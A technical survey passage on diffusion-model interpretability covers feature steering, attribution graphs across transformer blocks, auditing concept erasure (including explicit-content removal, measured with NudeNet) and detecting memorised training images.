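An edit that is too strong can push activations outside their normal range. The usual sign is that damage keeps growing after the intended change has levelled off. In one attempt by Xu and colleagues to make a dress red, doubling ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without increasing the gain. Where the intended change has not levelled off, the choice of strength is a trade-off. When Konovalova and colleagues steered FLUX.1-schnell away from drawing glasses, stronger edits removed glasses from more images but also moved the images further from the originals:

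| Strength | Images with glasses | FID between edited and original images |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 93.2% | – |
| 10 | 86.3% | 57 |
| 20 | 78.9% | 77 |
| 30 | 52.2% | 104 |

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), increasing the steering strength made cyberpunk and steampunk styles steadily stronger in FLUX.1-schnell, while the main content stayed recognisable. Testing a range of strengths shows whether any of them change the style while keeping the content recognisable.

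Information can also bypass the edited layer, and an edit that works only at very high strength is a sign of this. Tinaz and colleagues needed large strengths to move objects, and suggest that the skip connections and the unprompted pass both weakened their edits. The skip connections are the more likely cause, because leaving the unprompted pass unedited should amplify the edit within a single step, by the guidance arithmetic above. Editing the skip connections together with the bottleneck would test this explanation.

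A direction may cover only part of a concept. Let X⁻ and X⁺ be a block's inputs without and with the concept, and R⁻ and R⁺ its updates. Adding the difference between the updates, R⁺ − R⁻, produces the output

X⁻ + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻) = X⁻ + R⁺

The true output with the concept is X⁺ + R⁺, so the edit omits X⁺ − X⁻, the part that earlier blocks contributed. Konovalova and colleagues therefore compute their directions from the block's full output. Steering the attention output instead suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy about equally well but disturbed other subjects more. For ordinary dogs, the FID from the original images was 56 with the attention output and 37 with the full output. Dictionaries trained on block updates have the same gap, because their features describe only what one block adds.

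Later steps may undo an edit that initially worked. Tinaz and colleagues scored finished images, so their results don't show whether the early style edits failed because they never introduced the style or because the remaining thirty steps removed it. A researcher could find out by recording the style feature's strength at each step after the edit ends. If the strength starts high and then falls back to its level in the unedited run, the later steps removed the change.

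Finally, a feature can detect a concept without producing it. For example, a feature may be reliably active on glasses, but adding it at any reasonable strength doesn't put glasses on a face. Xu and colleagues retrieve features by what activates them, and suggest this is why better retrieval increased the intended change without consistently reducing damage elsewhere. A safer method is to shortlist features by their activity, test each one on a few seeds, and measure the effect of the best on new seeds. A further test is to remove the chosen feature from runs in which the model draws glasses unaided. If the glasses remain, the model can draw them without that feature.

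## Tracing how features act on one another within a step

A feature dictionary describes what is active in each layer, but not how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Suppose a text feature for "stop sign" and an image feature for red are both active. The text feature may activate the image feature, or something earlier may activate both. Intervening on one feature can show whether it affects the other, but with tens of thousands of features per layer, there are too many pairs to test them all.

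The main obstacle is the MLP, a network of thousands of nonlinear neurons that each transformer block applies separately at every position. An SAE feature usually affects many of these neurons, so its effect on a later feature depends on what else is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way around this for language models, and *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapted it to diffusion transformers. The method produces an attribution graph, which estimates how much each earlier feature raised or lowered a chosen feature.

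### Replacing a sublayer with features

An SAE rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP's output from its input. If h is the input, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h′ + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where h′ is h after a rescaling and shift that depend on the timestep, as in the dictionaries of Huang and colleagues. Training makes ŷ close to the MLP's true output and penalises the sum of the strengths z, so that few features are active at once. Each feature therefore has two directions. Its row of W_enc determines what activates it, and its column of W_dec is what it adds to the output.

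Mazur and colleagues worked mainly with FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled model that generates an image in four steps without guidance. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams that interact only through joint attention, and another 38 blocks process the two together. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in the first 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. At three blocks, the transcoders were as accurate as SAEs of the same design, or slightly more accurate, for a given number of active features.

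The timestep input made little difference for the image stream but mattered more for the text stream. Without it, the text transcoder at layer 6 had twice the error, and the one at layer 12 needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. Replacing all 32 MLPs at once gave final latents with an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The new images kept the composition but differed in fine detail.

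### Splitting a feature's input into contributions

To trace one feature, the researchers fix a prompt, a starting noise and a step, then run the original model once. They store the attention patterns, the divisors that normalise each activation, and the difference between each MLP's true output and its transcoder's prediction, and hold all three constant. The stored differences, called error terms, make the modified network reproduce the original output on this input, apart from rounding.

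With those parts frozen and the same features active, everything that remains is linear. Let q be the target feature's input just before its ReLU. It splits exactly into a constant plus contributions from earlier features, error terms and the network's inputs, meaning the prompt and the noisy latent. The contribution of feature i is

A_i = z_i · (g ⊙ gate)ᵀ d_i

Here z_i is the feature's strength, d_i is its column of W_dec, and the gate is the set of values that scale the block's MLP output. The vector g measures how much q changes when the activation entering the next block changes. One backward pass from the target gives g at every layer and position in both streams, so text features can have direct edges to image features.

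For an invented example with two channels, let d_i = (0.6, 0.8), gate = (0.5, 1) and g = (1, 0.25). The weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the feature's strength is 4, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. Suppose the prompt is "a white stop sign", the target is an image feature for red, and the full list of contributions is as follows.

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
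| Text feature for "stop sign" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Text feature for "white" | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Error terms | – | – | 0.6 |
| Prompt and noisy latent, directly | – | – | 0.3 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.5 |
| Total (q) | | | 1.2 |

The total is positive, so the red feature is active. If the "stop sign" feature were absent and nothing else changed, q would be −0.8 and the red feature would turn off. In a real network, other things also change, including the attention patterns.

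### From one target to a graph

The first backward pass finds only the target's direct sources. To find what activates them, the researchers repeat the calculation for each important source, using up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes on one GPU. They choose what to trace next by estimating each feature's influence along all the paths found so far. In the example, the contributions other than the constant have a total size of 4.1, so the "stop sign" feature's share is 2.0/4.1, or 49%. An earlier feature that supplies 30% of the input to "stop sign" would have about 15% influence along that path. Features that never get their own pass go into a separate kind of error term.

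For an image feature, the graph at this stage has about 10,000 nodes, because each feature counts separately at each position. Summing a feature's contributions over positions reduces this to about 900 nodes, although positive and negative contributions at different positions can cancel. Pruning then keeps the features that account for 80% of the influence in each stream, and the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. The median graph for an image feature still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges, so an analyst has to group related features by hand before drawing any conclusion.

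The exact accounting applies to the frozen network. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the frozen network can match the original's output on one input and still respond differently to changes. Mazur and colleagues therefore took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured the effect on the other 29. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 in graphs of image features and 0.55 in graphs of text features. Pairs with the same predicted influence could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. The test compared only the sizes of effects, so it doesn't confirm that features with negative edges lower their targets.

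### From text to image during the run

To see how the graphs change over time, the researchers traced 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature at all four steps, which gave 80 graphs. For each graph, they added up the sizes of all contributions and calculated the share that came from the text stream. They repeated this on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, at steps with the same noise levels. The table gives the average text share, with progress in brackets.

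| Noise in the latent | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9% (0%) | 77.9% (0%) | 91.5% (0%) |
| about 75% | 28.6% (25%) | 19.6% (38%) | 69.0% (50%) |
| about 50% | 11.1% (50%) | 10.8% (66%) | 56.2% (73%) |
| about 25% | 5.4% (75%) | 6.1% (84%) | 36.1% (88%) |

In FLUX.1-schnell, most of the change happens between the first and second steps. Edges between the streams also fall from 14.9% to 2.0% of all edges. The two FLUX models are nearly identical at the two lower noise levels, although they reach those levels at different points in the run. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium relies on text for much longer. At its first step, about half of all contributions come directly from the encoded prompt rather than through text features.

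A high text share doesn't mean that a new prompt could still change the picture. In the prompt-switching experiments, new prompts could no longer add accessories in half of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images after 47% progress, yet the text share in the Medium version is still 69% at 50% progress. The share can also be low even if the prompt was important, because by the fourth step anything the text added earlier is in the noisy latent and appears in the graph as coming from the image stream.

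The results of an intervention on FLUX.1-schnell were consistent with the graphs. The researchers suppressed a group of text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppression at the first two steps removed the cat from 26 of the 36 images (72.2%), and suppression at the last two steps removed it from none. The late failures are ambiguous in the same way as a failed prompt switch.

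To suppress a feature, the researchers multiplied its strength by −30, which reverses its contribution and makes it thirty times as large. In the stop sign example, this would turn a contribution of 2.0 into −60. The experiment therefore shows that suppressing the cat features this way at early steps can remove the cat, but not that the model would fail to draw a cat if those features were absent.

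### Using a graph to choose what to change

Image generators often ignore an unusual colour in a prompt and draw, for example, a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues traced an image feature for red and found that text features on the object's name strengthened it, while features for the requested colour weakened it. In a first test on three prompts with 30 seeds each, suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of images. Suppressing three associated text features as well produced it in 26 to 30 of the 30 images per prompt.

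Four features might do better than one simply because there are more of them. The researchers therefore compared ways of choosing the three features to use alongside the red one, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each and a factor of −80. One method was to choose the features most active on the prompt, another was to choose those whose activity differed most from their activity on a neutral prompt, and a third was to choose those most often active together with the red feature over 48 prompts. One annotator labelled the images without knowing which method had produced them.

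| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Red + three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Red + three by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Red + three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Red + three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

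The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. Its features destroyed fewer objects, which is a clearer advantage, but this result is fragile. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 and was not significant. The damage was also concentrated in one prompt, a blue strawberry, for which the graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 images. They destroyed only about three objects across the other prompts. The number of prompts therefore matters more here than the number of images, which was 240 per method.

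The advantage was larger in the other two models. For the next table, the vision-language model labelled every image, and the percentages cover only cases where the unedited image was red.

| Model | Requested colour: graph | Requested colour: co-activation | Destroyed: graph | Destroyed: co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 79.3% | 72.1% | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.9% | 62.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |
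| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 65.7% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 57.6% |

Graphs can also reveal features that inhibit others, which a ranking by activity can't distinguish from features that help. One text feature, most active on the word "dog", had many negative edges to cat features. On dog prompts, reversing this feature never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features produced a cat in one of 36 images. Combining the two edits produced a cat in 13 of 36. The combined edit used weaker factors, −20 for the dog features instead of −60, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative edges. Adding a condition that changes only the dog features, at −20, would isolate it.

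In another case, the graph of a layer-12 feature for reflections led back to one dominant source in layer 11. When the researchers suppressed the earlier feature, the reflection disappeared or weakened in 44 images, and the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of them. When they suppressed the later feature, the reflection disappeared or weakened in 48 images, and the surface stayed intact in only 18. As a control, they multiplied the strength of two layer-11 features with about 1% of the dominant source's contribution by the same factor, and none of the 85 images changed. The control is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiplying the strength of a barely active feature hardly changes the activation.

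A failed edit can also show how little a feature affects the image. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text stream had features for emptiness, but amplifying them raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images. The model represented the negation but made little use of it when generating the image, and a probe on the text stream would not show this difference.

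### What the graphs leave out

Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step. On average, when the graph explains an image feature, the features in the final graph account for 46% of the input being explained, error terms for 30%, and the prompt and latent directly for 12%. Cut-offs and pruning remove the rest. When it explains a text feature, the graph's features account for 84%. An auditor who traces an image feature can expect about half of the explanation to be missing or unlabelled.

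The graphs also stop at the sixteenth block, so they leave out FLUX.1-schnell's last three blocks with separate streams and the 38 joint blocks that follow. The interventions do pass through these later blocks, so they test a feature's effect on the finished image but don't show how the later blocks produce it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which uses guidance, a graph covers only the prompted half of the computation.

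The case studies came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. Mazur and colleagues kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later test succeeded. The examples show what researchers can find with graphs, but not how often a graph of an arbitrary feature would be this useful.

Freezing attention hides why the model attends where it does, which can matter a lot, as in one small model trained to add. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained this one-layer diffusion transformer on pictures of the letters A to W, which stand for the numbers 0 to 22. Given two letters, the model draws the letter for their sum, starting again from 0 after 22, so W and F (22 and 5) give E (4).

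With one fixed picture per letter, the researchers could work out the calculation. The model represents each number as an angle, and adding numbers means adding angles by the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The attention weights supply one factor in each product and the value vectors the other. These products appear in the input to the MLP's nonlinearity. An attribution graph with frozen attention would treat the weights as constants, so it would show only the factor in the value vectors and omit the multiplication that makes the answer correct.

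With 256 pictures per letter and many denoising steps, the same kind of model did the arithmetic early in the run and refined the drawing later. Kim, Park and colleagues added noise to a picture of a wrong answer and tested whether the model could still correct it. The time when the model stopped being able to do so correlated closely with when the signal in its activations spread from a few frequencies to many (R² = 0.84 across versions of the task).

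### A circuit paper without traced circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) describes its method as circuit-level analysis, but it measures whole layers and attention heads. Roy trained a 262-million-parameter model on small synthetic and real faces. Removing the middle layers raised the denoising error by 154%, compared with 24% for the first encoder layers. These results suggest that the middle layers matter more in that model, but they don't show what those layers compute or which earlier parts they depend on.

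Roy also labels attention heads by function, such as edge detector or texture analyser, based on how widely their attention spreads. A narrow spread is compatible with many functions, and Roy did not test the labels by removing individual heads. The data show no reliable difference in circuit complexity between real and synthetic faces, although the paper's main claim is that real faces need more complex circuits. Across five training runs, the ratio of the two complexity scores was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.10. Some figures in the paper are also inconsistent, such as the range of ablation effects, which is 25.6% to 128.3% in the abstract and 23.5% to 153.8% in the results section.

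### What a graph across steps would need

No published work appears to have traced a graph of features from one denoising step to another. The closest is Yeung and colleagues' linear predictor, which describes how a layer's activations at two steps vary together, but not how the network computes one from the other.

The connection between steps is the simple part. With four equal flow matching steps, the latent entering the last one is

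x = ε − 0.25 (v̂_1 + v̂_2 + v̂_3)

where ε is the starting noise and v̂_1 to v̂_3 are the network's outputs at the first three steps. This sum is exact. It would split the noisy latent, which Mazur and colleagues leave as a single kind of input, into the starting noise and one part per earlier step. An edge from feature i at step j to a target at the last step would then be

A = −0.25 z_i Gᵀ J d_i

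Here J carries the feature's direction d_i through the remaining blocks of step j to the velocity, and G measures how much the target's input changes with the latent. Other paths would run through the steps in between.

Calculating J is the hard part, because it requires transcoders for the three remaining separate-stream blocks and the 38 joint blocks. Errors would also build up across steps. If features explained 46% of the input at each of four steps and these shares multiplied, a path through all four would account for about 4%. Freezing attention would also leave out any effect an early feature has on a later one by changing where the model attends. With guidance, every step would need two graphs, one with the prompt and one without.

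A graph for a model with self-conditioning would need another kind of edge. In *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026), for example, the network predicts the DINO features of the finished image and passes this prediction to the next step along with the latent. A graph that connected steps only through the latent would omit the prediction's effect on the next step.

A researcher could start with less compute by removing one feature at a time at the first step of FLUX.1-schnell, finishing the run with the same starting noise, and recording how every transcoder feature changes at the later steps. Testing 1,000 features would take at most 4,000 forward passes and no new transcoders. This would measure each feature's total effect on later steps, including effects through attention and the unmodelled blocks, but not the path each effect takes.

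## Checking whether a removed concept is gone

Developers often want to remove a concept from an image generator, such as explicit content, an artist's style or one kind of object. They can change the model's weights, or keep the weights and suppress the concept's features during every generation. In both cases, an auditor has to check how completely the concept is gone and what else the removal damaged.

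### Two routes, and why timing matters

A widely used way to change the weights is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It fine-tunes the model so that its output for a prompt c naming the concept matches a new target. For flow matching models, Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, write the target as

v(x_t, t, ∅) − η [v(x_t, t, c) − v(x_t, t, ∅)]

where v is the original model's velocity and η sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative weight, so the edited model responds to "horse" as the original would if guidance pushed it away from horses. Another method, UCE, calculates new values directly for the weights that process the prompt. Weight changes add no work during generation, but a new concept usually needs another edit. Suppression is easy to switch between concepts, but it protects only a model that the developer runs, because anyone who has the weights can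 leave it out.

Timing affects both fine-tuning and suppression. Fine-tuning uses latents from particular noise levels, so the edit may be weak at levels that training rarely covered. Suppression has to start before the object is fixed in the image. In FLUX.1-schnell, suppressing the cat features removed the cat only when it was done early.

### SAeUron: choosing features at every step

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, tested suppression on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects, 50 styles and its own fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained one dictionary at the decoder block whose removal most damaged objects, and another at the block whose removal most damaged styles. Each dictionary has 20,480 features and covers all fifty denoising steps without taking the timestep as input.

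To find a concept's features, they compare average strengths μ on images with and without the concept, separately at each timestep:

score_i(t) = μ_i(t, with) / Σ_j μ_j(t, with) − μ_i(t, without) / Σ_j μ_j(t, without)

Surkov and colleagues' transfer score has the same form, but here the selection can change during the run. That is useful because some features were active mostly in early steps and others in the middle and late ones. During generation, if a selected feature's strength z_i is above its overall average, the method replaces it with

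z_i′ = γ μ_i(t, with) z_i

where γ is negative. For styles, one feature and γ = −1 were enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned both settings for each object, using 1 to 30 features and γ from −5 to −30. If μ is 0.5, z is 2 and γ is −20, the new strength is −20, ten times the original and reversed. As with the cat features, a successful removal therefore doesn't show that the model needs the feature.

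The next table compares SAeUron with three methods that change weights. SalUn fine-tunes only the weights it identifies as most relevant to the concept. "Removed" is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognises the concept. The other columns give the share of other styles and objects that the classifier still recognises.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
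|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.4% | 78.8% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 62.5% |

SAeUron has the best average, but SalUn did better on all three object measures. The average is a poor guide because four of its six numbers measure how well a method preserves the concepts it wasn't meant to remove. With a perfect classifier, a method that changed nothing would average 67%, which is higher than UCE's score.

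Suppression is better suited to removing many concepts at once. With 49 of the 50 styles suppressed, the removal rate was 99.3% and the classifier still recognised the remaining style in 96.7% of images. But the dictionary's training data has to cover the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained a dictionary on half the styles, the removal rate was 99.8% for those styles and 51.0% for the others.

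The benchmark also counts a ruined image as a successful removal if the classifier can't recognise the object. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found severe artifacts when SAeUron used large negative multipliers to remove horses, while smaller multipliers left the horse partly visible. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for methods that steer away from a concept through the guidance formula.

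Cassano and colleagues instead used the features only to detect the object, then replaced the activation at each detected position with one from a random position elsewhere in the same image. This keeps each activation vector within the model's normal range and requires no tuning of the intervention's strength. Their best benchmark average was 95.3%, 3.8 points above earlier dictionary methods for removing objects.

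### What a fall from 59 to 1 measures

To check whether explicit content is gone, researchers usually count the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects in the generated images. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, SAeUron reduced the detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 743 to 18. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.04 to 14.37, so general image quality changed little.

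Lei and Yao used their shared dictionary to suppress explicit content in Stable Diffusion XL. On a benchmark of 142 prompts, the number of images with at least one detection fell from 59 to 1. The remaining rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.1% to 3.9%. For comparison, they quote published results of 37 images for UCE and 16 for the best earlier method.

Their abstract gives a different figure, a fall from 139 to 1, based on a larger prompt collection. They kept only the cases where NudeNet had detected something in the original image, so this figure can't show whether suppression adds detections to images that had none.

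Both results depend on what the detector counts. Of the 96 body parts it found in the original images for the 142 prompts, 65 were bellies, armpits or feet, and the one remaining detection was a foot. The choice of detector also matters. Ziv and Sharif found that after one removal, the share of a model's images flagged by NudeNet fell from 32.3% to 3.2%, a 90% reduction, while the share flagged by a second detector fell from 66.5% to 43.1%, a 35% reduction.

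The fall to 1 also says little about side effects. Lei and Yao report no score for image quality or unrelated prompts after the removal, and a model that produced only blank images would score zero detections. Their example images for other concepts show several kinds of incomplete removal:

- Suppressing a horse or a motorcycle sometimes produced something else, such as a person, often with the original object's shape or position. They attribute this to the coarse layout, which settles early and persists.
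- Removing a green truck left the green behind, and it spread into the background where the truck had been.
- Five artistic styles became weaker when they suppressed 50 features per block instead of 10, but did not disappear completely.

Styles were difficult partly because the method excludes features that are active more than 90% of the time. This filter can easily exclude many features of the cyberpunk style, such as neon colours and reflections, because they are spread across the whole scene.

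### Removal in few-step generators

A four-step generator has fewer later steps in which to correct an image that starts towards the removed concept. Ziv and Sharif compared few-step models with the slower models they were distilled from. They distilled one of the few-step models, FLUX SCFM, from FLUX.1-dev themselves. The next table gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged on 1,000 prompts for explicit content. EraseAnything is a fine-tuning method designed for flow matching models.

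| Removal method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 28 steps | Its Turbo version, 4 steps | FLUX.1-dev, 50 steps | FLUX SCFM, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

In every comparison, the few-step model has more unwanted content left after removal, but it also started with more. EraseAnything cut detections by 39% from the starting rate in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but by only 7% in Turbo. The gap is much smaller for ESD on the FLUX pair (78% against 74%), and UCE cut detections by 30% in Turbo and 24% in Large. How well removal works therefore depends on the method as well as the number of steps.

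Ziv and Sharif tested the effect of the number of steps alone by running the same edited weights with fewer steps. With EraseAnything, detections in FLUX.1-dev rose from 8.2% at 50 steps to 10.0% at 16. With ESD, detections in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large rose from 8.2% at 28 steps to 8.6% at 16. Using fewer steps may contribute to the gaps in the table, but these increases are much smaller than most of those gaps. The test stopped at 16 steps, so it doesn't settle how much the further reduction to four matters.

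Ziv and Sharif give more weight to how distillation changes the network. ESD pushes the model away from a concept direction, which is the difference between the model's outputs with and without the prompt. The directions for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Turbo had a cosine similarity of only 0.30, and Turbo's was longer. Turbo learned to reproduce guided outputs in a single pass, which could explain the extra length. But guidance alone would lengthen the direction without turning it, so distillation must have changed something else to produce the low similarity.

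Ziv and Sharif also found that small weight changes altered Turbo's output about twice as much as Large's. FLUX SCFM was hardly more sensitive than FLUX.1-dev, but removal was also weaker in FLUX SCFM, so sensitivity can't be the whole explanation. They describe their analysis as a diagnosis, not a complete causal account.

Their own method, DICE, fine-tunes the few-step model on latents spread evenly over all noise levels, because following the model's own few steps would concentrate training at high noise, where they found the largest distortions. DICE also penalises departures from the model's earlier outputs. It reduced NudeNet detections to 3.2% in Turbo and 5.3% in FLUX SCFM. But when Turbo generated five images per prompt, 12.3% of prompts still produced at least one flagged image. Training on latents from the model's own steps instead reduced detections further in both models but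 lowered image quality, so the even spread mainly protects quality in these models.

### Erased or merely avoided

A model may stop producing a concept because it can no longer draw it (destruction-based removal) or because the prompt no longer guides it to that concept (guidance-based avoidance). Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They applied seven weight-changing methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove ten objects and three art styles.

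With ordinary prompts, a classifier found the removed concept in at most 4.4% of images for every method, so this test can't separate the two cases. Researchers have recovered supposedly removed concepts from many edited models. Lu and colleagues also found that the two most thorough methods did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in about 53% of images, compared with 70 to 75% after ESD and UCE. They recommend using several kinds of test, because a method that looks thorough on one can look incomplete on another.

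The images a model draws in place of a removed concept are a further clue to whether the concept is gone. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of each edit and compared 25 images per concept. Methods that seemed to destroy the concept tended to settle on one nearby replacement, while ESD gave more varied images, like those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues warn that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. This clue doesn't help with feature suppression, which leaves the weights intact. Even if suppression turns every horse into a person, the model can draw horses again once the suppression stops.

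### Following the concept through the edited run

Feature dictionaries make it possible to check whether the model still represents the concept when the finished image doesn't show it. The auditor runs the original and edited models with the same prompts and starting noise, and records the concept's features at each step. These invented strengths for a horse feature show two edits that both produce images without a recognisable horse:

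| Progress | Original model | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

With edit A, the prompt still activates the feature at first, but the activation fades as the picture forms. With edit B, the feature is nearly absent at the start and returns from 40% of the way through denoising, which suggests that the edit works mainly at high noise. An auditor who checked only the first step would rank the two edits the wrong way round. For feature suppression, the auditor has to measure the feature's strength before the method suppresses it in each step, because afterwards the strength is whatever the method set.

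If the horse feature still activates after the edit, further tests are warranted, but this doesn't prove that the model can still draw a horse. The concept may also remain when the feature is inactive, because editing the weights can move it to directions that the dictionary learned from the original model doesn't cover. The auditor should therefore check that this dictionary still reconstructs the edited model's activations well, and train a new probe for the concept on those activations.

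### Damage to related concepts

Removal is most likely to harm concepts that share features with the target. For example, Lei and Yao found a feature on the bodies of cats, dogs and horses, so suppressing it to remove horses can also affect cats and dogs. Cywiński and Deja report weaker results when the model must keep a concept similar to the removed one. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) addresses this by training the dictionary to give different concepts distinct patterns of features.

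Changing a model's weights to remove one concept can also damage unrelated ones. Many methods redirect every removed concept to the same neutral replacement, such as an empty prompt. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how removing one concept affected others, and found that choosing a replacement to suit each concept preserved unrelated ones better.

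Benchmark averages can hide this damage. If removing horses lowered the recognition of cats and dogs by 40 points each and didn't affect the other 17 objects, the average over all 19 would fall by only 4.2 points. An auditor should report results for the concepts closest to the removed one separately. For some of these concepts, the right outcome is unclear. Lu and colleagues ask whether removing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's. The auditor can't say whether losing Munch's style is a failure unless the developer has decided this beforehand.

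## Checking for memorised training images

Some prompts make an image generator reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. These copies can reveal private photographs or infringe copyright. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites Midjourney, which blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid near-copies of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. Other prompts still produced them. The theoretical collapse time can't reveal such copies, so an auditor has to test for them.

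Most studies use a list of about 500 prompts that Ryan Webster compiled for Stable Diffusion 1 in 2023. Some of these prompts make the model reproduce the training image they captioned, some make it reproduce a different training image, and some make it copy only a fixed part of an image, called a template, while the rest varies. To confirm a copy, researchers usually compare the generated and training images with SSCD, a network trained to recognise copied pictures, and require a similarity above 0.7.

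### Why copying shows in the first step

*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains the early signs using the predicted clean image. At the first step, the latent is pure noise and contains no information about the result, so without a prompt an ideal network predicts the average of all training latents, μ. With an ordinary prompt, it predicts the average of the many images that fit the prompt. With a memorised prompt, it predicts something close to a single training latent, x*, from any starting noise. Guidance amplifies the difference from μ, moving the combined prediction to about μ + w(x* − μ).

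Suppose each of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's latent has a variance of 1 across the training images. A typical training latent is then √16,384 = 128 away from μ. If an ordinary prompt accounts for a tenth of the variance, the average latent for that prompt is about 40 away from μ.

Kim and colleagues tested 446 prompts from Webster's list on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 135 reproduced their paired image with any of 20 seeds, although others on the list copy a different image or only a template. For those 135, the prompted prediction was closer to the training image from the first step. The gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions peaked early and then shrank, because each guided step moves the latent towards the copy and both predictions are computed from that latent. A small gap late in the run can therefore mean that both predictions show the copied image.

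### The basic test

Wen and colleagues measure this gap in the network's noise estimates, averaged over the first n steps:

d = (1/n) Σ ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)‖

At each step, this length is a_t/s_t times the distance between the two predicted clean images. A sampler that uses guidance already computes both outputs, so the test adds almost no computation.

They compared Webster's 500 memorised prompts with 2,000 captions, user prompts and random strings that they assumed were not memorised. The table gives the share of memorised prompts detected when the threshold is set to flag 1% of the other prompts.

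| Seeds per prompt | First step | First ten steps | All fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 91.2% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| 32 | 95.4% | 98.8% | 98.6% |

Ten steps with one seed took 1.9 seconds. An older method, which checks whether finished images from different seeds resemble one another, detected 53% with 32 seeds and took 79 seconds.

These rates depend on the ordinary prompts used for comparison. In *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, Jeon, Kim and No (2024) repeated the one-seed, first-step test with 500 ordinary prompts from other sources and got a detection rate of 89.6% instead of 76.0%.

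### From several seeds to a decision

To choose a threshold, an auditor needs ordinary prompts similar in length and style to the ones being tested. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 of them for ten steps with four seeds each, averages the four scores for each prompt, and sorts the averages. Setting the threshold at the 11th highest average leaves ten prompts above it, a false-alarm rate of 1% (95% Wilson interval 0.5% to 1.8%).

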